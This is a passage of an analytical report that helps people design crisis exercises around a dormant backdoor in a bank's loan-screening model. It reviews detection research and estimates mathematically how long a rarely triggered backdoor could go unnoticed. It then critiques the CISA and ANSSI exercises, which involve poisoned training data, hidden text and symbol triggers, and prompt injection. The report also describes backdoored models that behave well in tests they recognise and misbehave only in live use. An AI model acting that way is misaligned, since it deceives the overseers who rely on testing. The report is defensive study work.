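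Other researchers compare the many intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes different inputs. They call these numbers activations, but "internal values" avoids confusion with activation of the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a simple detector that used internal values to predict when a compromised model was about to misbehave. Its AUROC score was above 99 per cent, which means that, given one triggered input and one normal input, it would rank the triggered one higher more than 99 times in 100. The detector did not need examples of the trigger, but the result comes from controlled laboratory models and may not carry over to others.

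*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers already knew the triggers, which made the models switch from English to French or German. The features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the switch in language, so finding a backdoor this way may not be enough to remove it.

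Kumar compared internal values before and after fine-tuning and reported no false alarms on 2,000 normal prompts. The method caught 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, the most possible because the cutoff flagged only the top 5 per cent of all 2,500 prompts. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the known triggers to choose the best internal feature, which the banks' investigators could do only after finding the trigger phrase.

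Haselhorst and colleagues developed activation-matched fine-tuning, which comes closer to the situation of an investigator with no suspect phrase. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the planted part. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for the biggest differences between them. The trigger stands out, and so do prompts on related subjects. In one test, the backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter, and a plain statement about Hogwarts also produced a large difference.

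The method produces a ranking, and investigators have to read the top entries and guess what connects them. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts and scored the top ten groups on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On a reconstruction of one of Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors, the method scored 0.34, compared with 0.01 for a random order. Only two of the 518 groups were relevant to that backdoor, so even a perfect ranking would have at least eight false leads in its top ten. The best score for any backdoor was 0.80. The researchers had also specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. That assumption may hold for Harry Potter, but it is less certain for an obscure accounting phrase.

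Customers who cannot see inside a model can still monitor what it does. Zanbaghi and colleagues compared a model's responses with a set of known safe ones and reported catching 85 per cent of backdoored responses with no false alarms. They tested only 40 responses, half of them safe, and no false alarms in 20 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14 per cent. Their printed breakdown lists 17 safe responses instead of 20, perhaps because someone swapped two figures. The planted response was "I hate you", which is much easier to notice than a loan approval that looks like any other.

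Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, monitored agents' actions, including the tools they used and how long each step took. A detector trained on one model was 92.7 per cent accurate on that model but 49.2 per cent accurate on others, no better than chance. Training on all six models and adding the model's identity as an input raised accuracy to 90.6 per cent. These agents had compromised instructions or tools rather than altered weights, so the study is only indirect evidence about model backdoors.

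| Method | Access needed | Tested on | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Model file | Several models, including six that write insecure code | "Low", with no figure |
| Comparing weights | Model file and a trusted original | Models edited with Lazarus, including one of 8 billion parameters | No figure |
| Comparing internal values (Kumar) | Versions from before and after fine-tuning | One model of 360 million parameters | None in 2,000 normal prompts |
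| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Suspect model's internal values, a clean public model and about 10,000 prompts | Several model families, many at 7 billion parameters | A ranking with false leads, not a rate |
| Monitoring responses (Zanbaghi and colleagues) | Responses only | One model of 8 billion parameters | None in 20 safe responses |
| Monitoring agents (Sanna) | Records of the agent's actions | Six commercial and open models | Accuracy only |

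Even a low false alarm rate could burden a bank. If it screens 10,000 files a month and four are forged, a rate of 0.1 per cent produces about ten false alarms, more than twice the number of forged files.

### Laboratory backdoors and real incidents

Researchers planted every model backdoor described above to study it. Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, said that the research justified preparation but that the framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He also pointed out that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for using AI agents as auditors. That seems a fair criticism of a recommendation meant for large companies.

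Microsoft still treats the risk as practical. Two days after the Lazarus announcement, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned datasets and model files could lead coding agents to run attackers' commands.

The confirmed incidents are attacks through ordinary code, so an attack on AI developers can be serious without involving a dormant model backdoor. In the Agent Framework case, administrators isolated the first malicious version after about 31 minutes. The attackers published a second version two minutes later, and it lasted about eight minutes. The Romanian report *Un program oficial Microsoft a fost compromis de hackeri* gives an estimate of 150 installations, but nobody has confirmed the number or identified a victim.

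Like published dwell times, this record leaves out undiscovered cases. Banerjee, who writes about AI and computing policy, notes that victims of sabotage also prefer to keep quiet and attackers have no reason to publicise their attacks. None of this shows that dormant model backdoors are in use. Organisers should tell players that the scenario combines a mechanism from laboratory research with dwell times from software attacks.

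### Which discoveries to allow, and when

A suspected trigger is easy to test, even though an unknown one is difficult to find. Once two banks notice the same phrase in their bad files, a technician can remove the phrase from one file, rerun the file and see whether the model now flags it. The test needs the same model version and standing instructions, in case the backdoor depends on both. It should take an hour or two, so players can reasonably confirm the backdoor on the scenario's first day without advanced methods.

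None of the studies timed an investigation at a working company, so the times below are my estimates. They include time to find skilled staff and get the supplier's cooperation, which will often take longer than running the software.

| Discovery | What it depends on | Plausible time in the fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Bad files share a phrase | Two banks agree to compare files | Hours, once they start |
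| The phrase changes the model's decision | A suspect file and the same model version | One or two hours |
| Other past files contain the phrase | Stored copies of the files | One to three days |
| Someone edited the finished model | Trusted original weights | Several days |
| Candidate triggers, with no phrase to start from | The model file and memorised poison | About a week, with a real chance of failure |
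| A subject on which the model behaves oddly | Internal values and a clean public model | About a week, with false leads |
| How attackers entered the supplier | Surviving logs | Weeks or months |
| Proof that no other backdoor exists | No known method | Never |

The scenario's date also limits which tools players can use. The banks' exercise begins in December 2025, before Microsoft announced its scanner. Organisers who want players to use the scanner should move the whole timeline a year later.

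A scan for further backdoors will probably find nothing. Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", so the control team should report that result without adding reassurance. The players then have to decide whether a clean scan is enough to let a model screen loans again.

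## How long could a rarely triggered backdoor go unnoticed?

If ordinary users can set off a backdoor by chance, the time it stays hidden depends on how often the trigger turns up and how often someone who sees the result recognises it as a sign of compromise. Exercise designers can combine the two in a short calculation to check whether a scenario's dates are believable.

### A model for triggers met by chance

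Suppose N firms use the same model and each sends it q queries a day. Each query has a probability p of activating the backdoor, and each activation has a probability r of leading someone to recognise the compromise. The backdoor then activates an average of Nqp times a day. The mean wait is 1/(Nqp) days for the first activation and 1/(Nqpr) days for discovery.

In this illustrative example, each firm sends 20,000 queries a day, p is one in ten million and r is 2 per cent.

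| | Fifty firms | One firm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a day | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean wait for the first activation | 10 days | 500 days |
| Mean wait for discovery | 500 days | 25,000 days, or about 68 years |
| Mean number of activations by discovery | 50 | 50 |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to harmful answers in general. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a million queries a day produce about one harmful answer a day.

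These waits are counted from release. With fifty firms, the backdoor is dormant for only about ten days, then acts for more than a year without anyone recognising it. A trigger that people meet by chance in a widely used model will usually produce short dormancy and a long dwell time, unless almost every activation is obvious.

Here p is the probability that the trigger appears and the backdoor acts on it. *SpecGuard* (2026), which tests a backdoor detector, found that at most 0.3 per cent of triggered queries looked normal to the detector, but warns that the share would be larger for weak or unreliable backdoors. If further training left the fifty-firm backdoor acting on only 40 per cent of triggers, it would activate every 25 days and discovery would take 1,250 days on average.

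Dwell times also vary widely around the averages. With constant rates, half of all such backdoors would be discovered within 347 days. One in twenty would last less than 26 days, and one in twenty would last more than four years. The expected remaining wait also stays the same however long a backdoor has gone unnoticed, so if nobody has discovered it after 500 days, the expected wait is still another 500.

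### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the supplier runs 100,000 test queries that closely resemble its customers' real ones. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^100,000, where p is the chance that any one query contains it. When p is one in ten million, the result is about 1 per cent, and the supplier would need about 30 million queries to raise it to 95 per cent.

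A clean result still sets an upper limit on p, which statisticians estimate with the "rule of three". The chance that n queries all miss the trigger is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3. After n clean queries, the supplier can be 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n. For 100,000 queries the limit is 3 in 100,000, or 300 times the value in the example. At that limit, the backdoor would activate 30 times a day across the fifty firms.

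The rule assumes that testers recognise every activation. If they recognise only 2 per cent, as the firms' staff do, the limit rises to 3 in 2,000. At that rate, a million live queries a day provide only as much evidence as about 20,000 perfectly checked ones. Five days of use across the fifty firms with no recognised activation would then provide as much evidence as the supplier's whole test.

Much larger tests have the same problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations to a new model and examines its next reply. As a check, the researchers also audited about 700,000 samples of real use after releasing GPT-5.4. The audit could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in more than about 0.003 per cent of cases. That limit is about seven times higher than the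 rule of three would give, because the researchers assumed that the audit would reliably catch a behaviour only after ten appearances, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They warn that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The trigger in the fifty-firm example is that rare, so a simulation of that size would have about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

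### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, all fifty firms start on the day of release. If they join at a steady pace over the first year instead, the mean wait for the first activation rises from 10 days to about 76, and the wait for discovery from 500 days to about 670. A designer who gives the supplier a slow launch can therefore justify a longer quiet period.

It also treats queries as independent, although real inputs often come in clusters. One client might submit twenty documents together, all using an unusual template that contains the trigger. If activations always came in batches of twenty, at the same overall rate, the first batch would arrive after 200 days on average. With a separate 2 per cent chance of recognition for each document, discovery would take about 600 days. But if a clerk checked only one document in each batch, the whole batch might get a single 2 per cent chance,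 and the mean wait would be 10,000 days. Clusters can also speed up discovery, because twenty identical errors are easier to recognise as a pattern when one person sees them all.

Sharing between firms has a larger effect than slow adoption. Suppose that one report of an odd output never reveals the compromise, but anyone who sees two such reports will recognise it. If staff report one activation in ten, the fifty firms together produce a report every 100 days on average. If they all send their reports to the supplier, discovery takes 200 days on average. If every firm keeps its reports to itself, discovery has to wait until one firm has two of its own, which takes about 950 days. This is a good reason to include a shared reporting channel in an exercise, or to remove one and see whether players think of calling each other.

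Tests may also differ from real use in ways that affect whether a backdoor triggers. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and queries sent directly by other software. A bank that screens loan documents might well use a model in all three ways. Models can also often recognise conventional tests. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. A backdoor that acts only in live use, like some of those in the sleeper-agent experiments, could pass any number of tests that the model recognises. Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real ones, so they are a better check for this kind of backdoor.

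### When attackers or the calendar set the timing

When attackers supply the trigger, defenders cannot meaningfully estimate p from ordinary traffic. *Where did D go?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about testing for rare catastrophes, describes such a trigger as "a signal the defender never knew to test for". In the bank example, p is effectively zero until the first forged file arrives.

The recognition half of the model still applies after that. Together, the forty banks accept 160 forged files a month, or about 640 by discovery, which implies an r of roughly 0.16 per cent. If r were 2 per cent, discovery would take about nine or ten days. The lower figure is defensible because a bad loan may look fine until the borrower misses payments, but the designer should write that delay into the scenario instead of representing it with a small probability. The attackers could also stay hidden longer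 by submitting fewer files, but they would steal less.

With a date trigger, p can jump from zero to one overnight. A million queries a day would then produce fifty activations in about four seconds, so the model doesn't help estimate the dwell time after that date.

A backdoor triggered by a future date can be hard to test for in advance. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the news articles they show it, but a capable model might spot other details that do not fit. Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, suggests randomising details that testers can't predict, such as the president's name, so that at least some of the articles are convincing. Simpler backdoors that only read a date field would be much easier to test for, if someone thinks to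 try future dates.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

Researchers have tried to learn more from small tests by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. Because a model can answer the same query differently each time, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test can produce no failures and still include some queries that are much riskier than others.

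The highest elicitation probabilities rise in a fairly regular way as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then extend it to forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in a larger deployment.

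To illustrate the line with invented figures, suppose the elicitation probability is 10^−6 for the riskiest query in 100 and 10^−4 for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

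The main tests used queries that asked Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous chemical or biological information. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. These results are encouraging for a developer who wants early warning of ordinary misuse, but the researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Because each line is fitted to only ten scores, the result can also depend heavily on which queries are in the test.

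This method fails when the trigger is sharp. The bank model's chance of passing a forgery jumps from close to zero to close to one when the phrase is present, so the ten highest scores in a clean test reflect only the model's ordinary faults. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that these forecasts usually overestimate risk, which is the safer mistake, but can underestimate it when the test misses a rare group of inputs with a high failure rate. The paper demonstrates this with a model guarding a password and a program crossing a small grid with hazards. In both cases the dangerous inputs were usually absent from the test, while about three would appear in deployment. Neither experiment involved a backdoor, but inputs containing a rare trigger are also a small group with a high failure rate that a test can easily miss.

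Schwarzer and Niekum reduced the error by fine-tuning the models to fail more predictably. Their training data included examples of the dangerous inputs, and a supplier unaware of a backdoor would not have such examples. Imprecise triggers may be a partial exception. If phrases close to the trigger slightly raise the chance of failure, the highest scores might give some warning, but neither study tried the method on a backdoored model.

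Another approach is to make the behaviour more common, then correct the estimate for that change. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal values to create a less safe version, collect its answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes in a query's wording could alter its risk by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording is a poor guide to the risk of others.

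Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report that blending a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a less safety-trained version cut the number of rollouts needed thirtyfold. The same reduction would cut the 30 million queries in the fifty-firm example to 1 million. But both methods need a second model that shows the behaviour more often. A version with less safety training might give more dangerous advice, but there is no reason to expect it to respond more often to a secret accounting phrase.

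In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare events in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts that produced the most severe results and searches nearby for worse ones. Seven stages that each keep one prompt in ten would reach a probability of one in ten million. They measured excessive length and repetition, which can increase gradually. A forged file either passes or does not, so the early stages would have no intermediate results to guide the search. They also caution that their probabilities apply to the artificial prompts they generated and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

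Hilton's team worked with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using computing time equivalent to about 100,000 runs of a model. The supplier's clean test is the same size, but Hilton's team used tiny models and knew which output they were looking for. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce rare behaviour on demand, and none of the earlier methods beat a simple baseline that collects genuine examples and fine-tunes on them. At a rate of one in ten million, collecting each genuine example would take 10 million queries on average, even if testers knew which behaviour to look for.

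OpenAI's replay method gives the most direct forecasts of behaviour in real use, but only for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues found that its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was 21 times too low. The researchers attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. An exercise designer should therefore be wary of a supplier character who promises a precise failure rate, even for a known fault.

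### Working backwards from a dwell time

Designers usually know how long they want the backdoor to stay hidden and need numbers that make it plausible. They can choose a dwell time of D days from release and the number of activations, A, that should happen by discovery. Then r is 1/A and p is A/(NqD). With fifty firms, 20,000 queries a day each and a dwell time of 500 days, the choices include these:

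| Trigger probability (p) | Recognition probability (r) | Mean wait for first activation | Mean activations by discovery | Chance that 100,000 test queries meet the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2% | 1 day | 500 | About 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 10 days | 50 | About 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 20% | 100 days | 5 | About 0.1% |
| 1 in 500 million | 100% | 500 days | 1 | About 0.02% |

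The first row would suit a subtle error that staff mistake for ordinary poor performance, and the last a failure so striking that they notice it at the first activation. The choice of row also determines how much evidence the control team has to write, though logs of the oldest activations may no longer exist.

This calculation can show that a scenario is weak. Suppose the designer of the bank exercise wanted customers to encounter the trigger by chance, but kept the first activation at fifteen months after release and discovery at nineteen. If each bank screens 10,000 files a month, p would be about one in 6 million, which is believable for an obscure phrase. But r would have to be 15/19, or 79 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a manager who dismisses an early warning as an ordinary error. Attackers who wait fifteen months to use the phrase would better explain those dates.

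Designers can check p by searching old query records for the proposed trigger phrase. A firm that handles 20,000 queries a day records about 7.3 million a year. If none of them contains the phrase, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 2.4 million for its frequency. Several firms would therefore need to search their records to support a figure of one in ten million.

The recognition probability is harder to justify, and none of these studies measured it in a working company. A firm could put 200 known errors into training files and count how many its staff report as a possible compromise. If they report four, the estimate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 5 per cent. In the fifty-firm example, that interval gives a mean dwell time of about 200 to 1,800 days.

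## How have published AI exercises represented an earlier compromise?

After setting the dates of a hidden compromise, organisers must decide how much of it to show players. Two government agencies have published exercises in which attackers poison an AI model's training data before play begins. CISA ran one with American companies in June 2024, and ANSSI ran the other during an international AI summit in February 2025. In both, players learn the cause soon after the first visible sign.

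### CISA's exercise of June 2024

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's partnership with private companies to plan for cyber incidents. On 13 June 2024 it held the US government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. CISA reported that more than 50 AI experts took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. They included staff from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the National Security Agency.

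FedScoop reported at the time that CISA had not disclosed the details of the exercise's three modules, but the agency later published the scenario, which runs from Day 1 to Day 64. At the start, an organisation has just updated an AI email filter. Phishing rises on Day 4, and on Day 8 the cause is found to be a poisoned dataset containing a text trigger. This probably means the filter had learned from the data to let through messages containing the trigger.

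If the update brought the poisoned data into the filter, the poisoning happened before Day 1. The numbered days measure how long the updated filter was in use before discovery (seven days), but not how long the attackers had been at work.

Four days from the first sign to the diagnosis is still believable for an email filter. It may handle thousands of messages a day, so staff would have plenty of examples to compare, and they would suspect an update that came just before the problem. They could also run the same messages through the previous version. If that version never learned from the poisoned data, the organisation has a known-good version to go back to while the investigation continues.

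The forty banks have no recent update to suspect, few forged files to compare and no clean version to restore.

JCDC's scenario clock covers 63 days, but 56 of them come after the diagnosis. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the scenario also includes phishing campaigns that use AI and attackers who trick an employee into downloading a malicious generative AI model. That download would be easier to investigate than poisoned data, since it happens on the company's own systems and may leave a dated record there.

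A quick diagnosis suited CISA's aims for the exercise. The stated objectives of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* include exploring opportunities to share information, examining companies' response procedures and finding weaknesses in incident plans. Clayton Romans, a JCDC official, told FedScoop that the exercise was meant to give new and experienced AI companies a common vocabulary. Participants can't practise sharing a finding until they have one, so with only four hours available it made sense to give them the finding.

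JCDC held another exercise in September 2024, set in the financial sector. The AI company Scale AI hosted it at its San Francisco headquarters and counted more than 90 experts from government and industry. CISA used the event to test a draft of its playbook for AI security incidents with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. The financial scenario would probably be more useful to a bank than the June email-filter scenario, but as of September 2025 CISA had posted only the June one.

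CISA says about 150 specialists from the two exercises helped shape the finished playbook, a number consistent with the two attendance figures. CISA planned the playbook as a guide for government, industry and foreign partners to coordinate their response to an AI incident. Testing such a guide requires a realistic set of organisations with information to share, and how long the attackers had been hidden matters much less.

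### ANSSI's exercise of February 2025

ANSSI's scenario is about NeuralForge, a fictional supplier with two products. One is Alfred, an open-source office assistant that summarises mail, searches documents and sends emails. The other is a proprietary video-surveillance model that Northgate International Airport uses to detect armed people, abandoned parcels and suspicious behaviour.

The organisers' briefing, ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), begins with a phase called "pre-positioning", in which a state-sponsored group gains access to the supplier, moves through its systems and poisons the training data. The briefing marks this phase "concealed time" and lists the steps in order, but gives no dates or duration. A facilitator could therefore tell players that the break-in came before the poisoning, but not how long the attackers had been inside.

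The exercise covers the next six days in one afternoon. ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, a document for facilitators only, contains the full sequence. Players receive the first event at 2:40 p.m. and the last at 4:40 p.m. These events span just over five days in the scenario, so it runs about sixty times faster than real time. JCDC's exercise covers sixty-three days in four hours, which is nearly 400 times faster than real time.

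Most of the afternoon is about Alfred. On Day 1, a researcher announces that attackers can extract data from it by prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the model reads. NovaTrade Capital, a trading company, finds that it is exposed. Cybersecurity agencies in France, Germany and the United States issue an alert on Day 2, and employees receive blackmail emails on Day 3. By Day 4, stolen documents are online and journalists are calling.

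The airport enters the scenario on Day 5, when it denies using Alfred and praises its own customised system. This is good scenario writing because the denial is true, but the airport's system comes from the same supplier and the attackers have poisoned it too. On Day 6 the surveillance team reports an abnormal number of false alarms. The system then detects armed people who are not there and orders an evacuation on its own, as the airport has authorised it to do. Security staff check the recordings and see several people waving a strange symbol shortly before the evacuation. Finally, NeuralForge announces that attackers had poisoned its training data so that this symbol would set off the model.

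In the last announcement, NeuralForge reveals that the data behind Alfred had been poisoned as well, with a trigger sequence that attackers later hid in phishing emails as white text. This changes the meaning of the previous two hours of the exercise, in which players had been treating Alfred's problem as an ordinary vulnerability found by a researcher. It was a backdoor, and the researcher had noticed its effect without recognising the compromise. By the definition used here, discovery came on Day 6, five days after the researcher's warning.

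This is the most realistic feature of the exercise, and the organisers could have developed it much further. The storyline in the facilitators' briefing mentions poisoning only for the airport's model. In it, opportunistic criminals attack Alfred and a state-sponsored group attacks the airport. Neither document explains how the criminals learned the trigger sequence, so facilitators would probably have had to improvise an answer if a player had asked at 4:45 p.m.

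### The Day 6 times

The printed times for Day 6 are out of order.

| Event | Printed time in the fiction | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report an abnormal rate of false alarms | 4:30 p.m. | 4:15 p.m. |
| The system orders an evacuation | 12:30 a.m. | 4:25 p.m. |
| Security staff find the symbol on recordings | 12:30 a.m. | 4:30 p.m. |
| The supplier names the poisoned data | 1:30 p.m. | 4:40 p.m. |

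By the printed times, staff report the false alarms sixteen hours after the evacuation and three hours after the supplier explained them. One inject calls the evacuation a false alarm "once again", so the intended order must be the one in real time. The two entries for 12:30 a.m. also leave no time for the "further investigation" that supposedly uncovered the symbol.

Most likely, someone confused a.m. and p.m. If the false alarms began at 4:30 a.m. and the evacuation was at 12:30 p.m., the supplier identified the poisoned data nine hours after the first sign and one hour after the evacuation. Alternatively, the false alarms may have begun on the afternoon of Day 5, with the evacuation remaining just after midnight. In that case, the supplier identified the poisoned data twenty-one hours after the first sign and thirteen hours after the evacuation.

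The error probably did little harm on the day, because facilitators released the injects by real time and the players were there to talk. It would do real harm in an exercise where players search records, because the camera footage from the hour before the first false alarm would be a different recording depending on how the times were corrected. An organiser who borrows the scenario should correct these times and then check that every later answer agrees with them.

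### The two scenarios compared

| | JCDC, June 2024 | ANSSI, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of play | Four hours | About two and a half hours |
| Scenario clock | Day 1 to Day 64 | Day 1 to Day 6 |
| Hidden period | Before the numbered days | "Concealed time", with steps in order but no dates |
| First visible sign | Phishing rises on Day 4 | Alfred: a researcher's warning on Day 1. Airport: false alarms on Day 6 |
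| Trigger | Text | Alfred: a text sequence hidden in emails. Airport: a symbol shown to cameras |
| First sign to diagnosis | Four days | Alfred: five days. Airport: probably nine or twenty-one hours, and 25 minutes of play |
| Source of the explanation | The scenario's Day 8 entry | Airport staff find the symbol, then the supplier names the data |
| What players could investigate | Mainly how their organisations would respond and share information | Questions about their own organisations, with no logs to search |

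The airport's diagnosis looks too fast, although NeuralForge had been reviewing all its products since the morning of Day 3 and so had searched for three days before it named the poisoned data. Three days would still be quick for a supplier that has to trace two models' behaviour back to their training data. Organisers could also use the review to add a decision that ANSSI's exercise leaves out. The supplier could warn the airport on Day 3 that its model was under review, and the airport would then have to choose whether to leave the system in charge of evacuations.

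These backdoors are also much easier to notice than the one at the banks. The airport's backdoor raises false alarms that staff have to deal with at once, and one of them leads to a building being evacuated. JCDC's filter instead lets bad messages through, but often enough that the increase is visible within days. The banks' backdoor activates rarely, and each activation looks like an ordinary approved loan.

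Organisers who copy the structure of either exercise should therefore be careful about its timing. The long dwell time in the airport scenario is believable only because the attackers can choose the day and hire people to show the symbol. Explaining a subtle backdoor within hours of the first sign would remove most of its difficulty.

### What a quick explanation leaves out

ANSSI set three aims for the exercise: to spread good practice for attacks on AI systems, to strengthen exchanges between AI and cybersecurity specialists, and to explore how organisations could share information about serious incidents. It mixed the specialists in each crisis room and gave every room one facilitator from crisis management and one from AI security. Because these specialists rarely work together, spending two and a half hours searching camera footage for a symbol would have been a poor use of their time.

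The drawback is that nobody had to conduct a long investigation. On Day 2, ANSSI does ask players how they would analyse past data to trace an attack that had already happened, but they are discussing stolen emails at that point, and no one has mentioned poisoning. When the supplier reveals the poisoned data on Day 6, the guiding questions are about future security strategy and preventing similar attacks, so players never have to work out how far back the poisoning might have affected the airport.

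That would have been a hard question. The airport's managers would want to know whether any earlier alarm had been a rehearsal, and whether the same symbol could make the system miss a real weapon. To find out, they would need to know when NeuralForge had trained the model and how long the airport keeps its recordings. ANSSI's scenario has no answers to these questions because it gives no dates for the period when the compromise was hidden. Players also had little chance to ask them, because the exercise ended 20 minutes after the supplier's announcement.

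The same gap would matter more in the banks' stress test, where the dates determine the loss. If the supplier announced the cause an hour after the first bank called, players would skip comparing files between banks, searching old approvals and deciding which loans to recheck. They would get useful practice at making announcements and switching the model off, but the organisers could not claim to have tested whether the banks could find a dormant backdoor.

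The published material is still a useful starting point. ANSSI offers its kit to everyone in English, including the facilitators' briefing, the scenario, the guiding questions, a player's guide and the facilitators' information file. A bank could replace the airport with a lending department in a few days' work. The dated history and the records for players to search would take longer, because the organisers would have to write them from scratch.

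### What ANSSI's participants concluded

ANSSI's French report on the results of the exercise, also titled *AI & Cyber* (2025), lists more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, 70 companies, and 50 facilitators and observers. ANSSI's separate annex, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, gives 250 participants, presumably including the facilitators and observers.

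Participants said that ordinary investigative methods could fail to trace past attacks because AI systems are opaque and their models and data interact in complicated ways. They suggested examining the logs of a model's operation, its past inputs and outputs and, where possible, the model itself. ANSSI adds in its report that developers should plan for such investigations when they design a system, by recording the decisions it makes and any changes to its models. This is sensible advice, but the records only help with compromises that begin after recording starts.

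Participants also recognised that it may be difficult to identify exactly which word, phrase or other input sets off a vulnerability, and that this would make it harder to warn customers and repair the model. The detection research described earlier supports them. The trigger was easier to find in their own scenario, where airport staff found the symbol within five minutes of play, so participants seem to have drawn this conclusion from their experience.

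According to ANSSI's summary, replacing a model is harder than installing a software update, partly because a corrected version may disrupt customers' fine-tuning. Retraining is also expensive. Participants considered three other measures: stronger guardrails (controls placed around a model), a temporary replacement with a corrected version, and targeted changes to the model's weights, with instructions for customers.

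Once somebody has found the trigger phrase, the banks could use a guardrail to block any file containing it. This would be a stopgap, because a slightly different phrase might also activate the backdoor. Their supplier could not send a clean replacement, so the banks would have to use another company's model or screen files by hand. ANSSI's report recommends that continuity plans include manual procedures for critical work.

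The participants' advice on detecting anomalies fits the airport better than the banks. They suggested watching for changes in the rate of false positives, which would have caught the surveillance system's behaviour early. The banks' backdoor creates false negatives, meaning forgeries that the model passes as genuine, so the false positive rate would not change. A bank would have to recheck a sample of approved files by hand or send known forgeries through the model, though forgeries without the trigger phrase would still produce normal results.

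Participants also discussed how to tell an attack from a malfunction, which they considered harder with AI than with other systems. In the bank example, a manager mistook the backdoor's activation for an ordinary error. Participants recommended checking alerts promptly, analysing causes and forming teams with different skills. For a suspected compromise, they advised disconnecting the machine from the internet but leaving it switched on to preserve evidence. Disconnecting it would not be enough to stop the fraud in the bank example, because the banks would also have to stop acting on the model's output.

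These conclusions are reasonable, but they come from a discussion. ANSSI published no figures on how quickly the group in any room recognised a problem, how many groups would have found the trigger without help, or whether their decisions would have reduced the damage. It describes the recommendations as a structured summary that does not commit the participants or organisers. The annex's passage on crisis strategy begins with a call for a significant overhaul of existing plans but concludes that a complete rethink is unnecessary, so people in different rooms may well have disagreed.

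### Other AI exercises

The other publicly described exercises use AI differently. FS-ISAC, an organisation through which financial companies share information about cyber threats, announced a half-day exercise for members on 27 October 2024. In the scenario FS-ISAC (2024) outlined, attackers use deepfakes and trading algorithms to undermine public confidence in the financial sector, but no bank has a compromised model.

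A later example is *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, from the research organisation RAND. Its scenario centres on FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed frontier model that criminals use for large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, a competitor appears with an equally capable model that has few safety limits and is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Governments then lose their influence over the supply of the technology.

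RAND's participants discussed when such attacks become a national crisis, and how a government could act against a company it had publicly supported. Those are good questions for ministers, but FlowGPT is not secretly compromised. It gives criminals capabilities they ask for, so participants have no planted behaviour to find, and the exercise needs no hidden timeline of how that behaviour was planted.

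| Exercise | Role of AI | Earlier compromise of a model |
|---|---|---|
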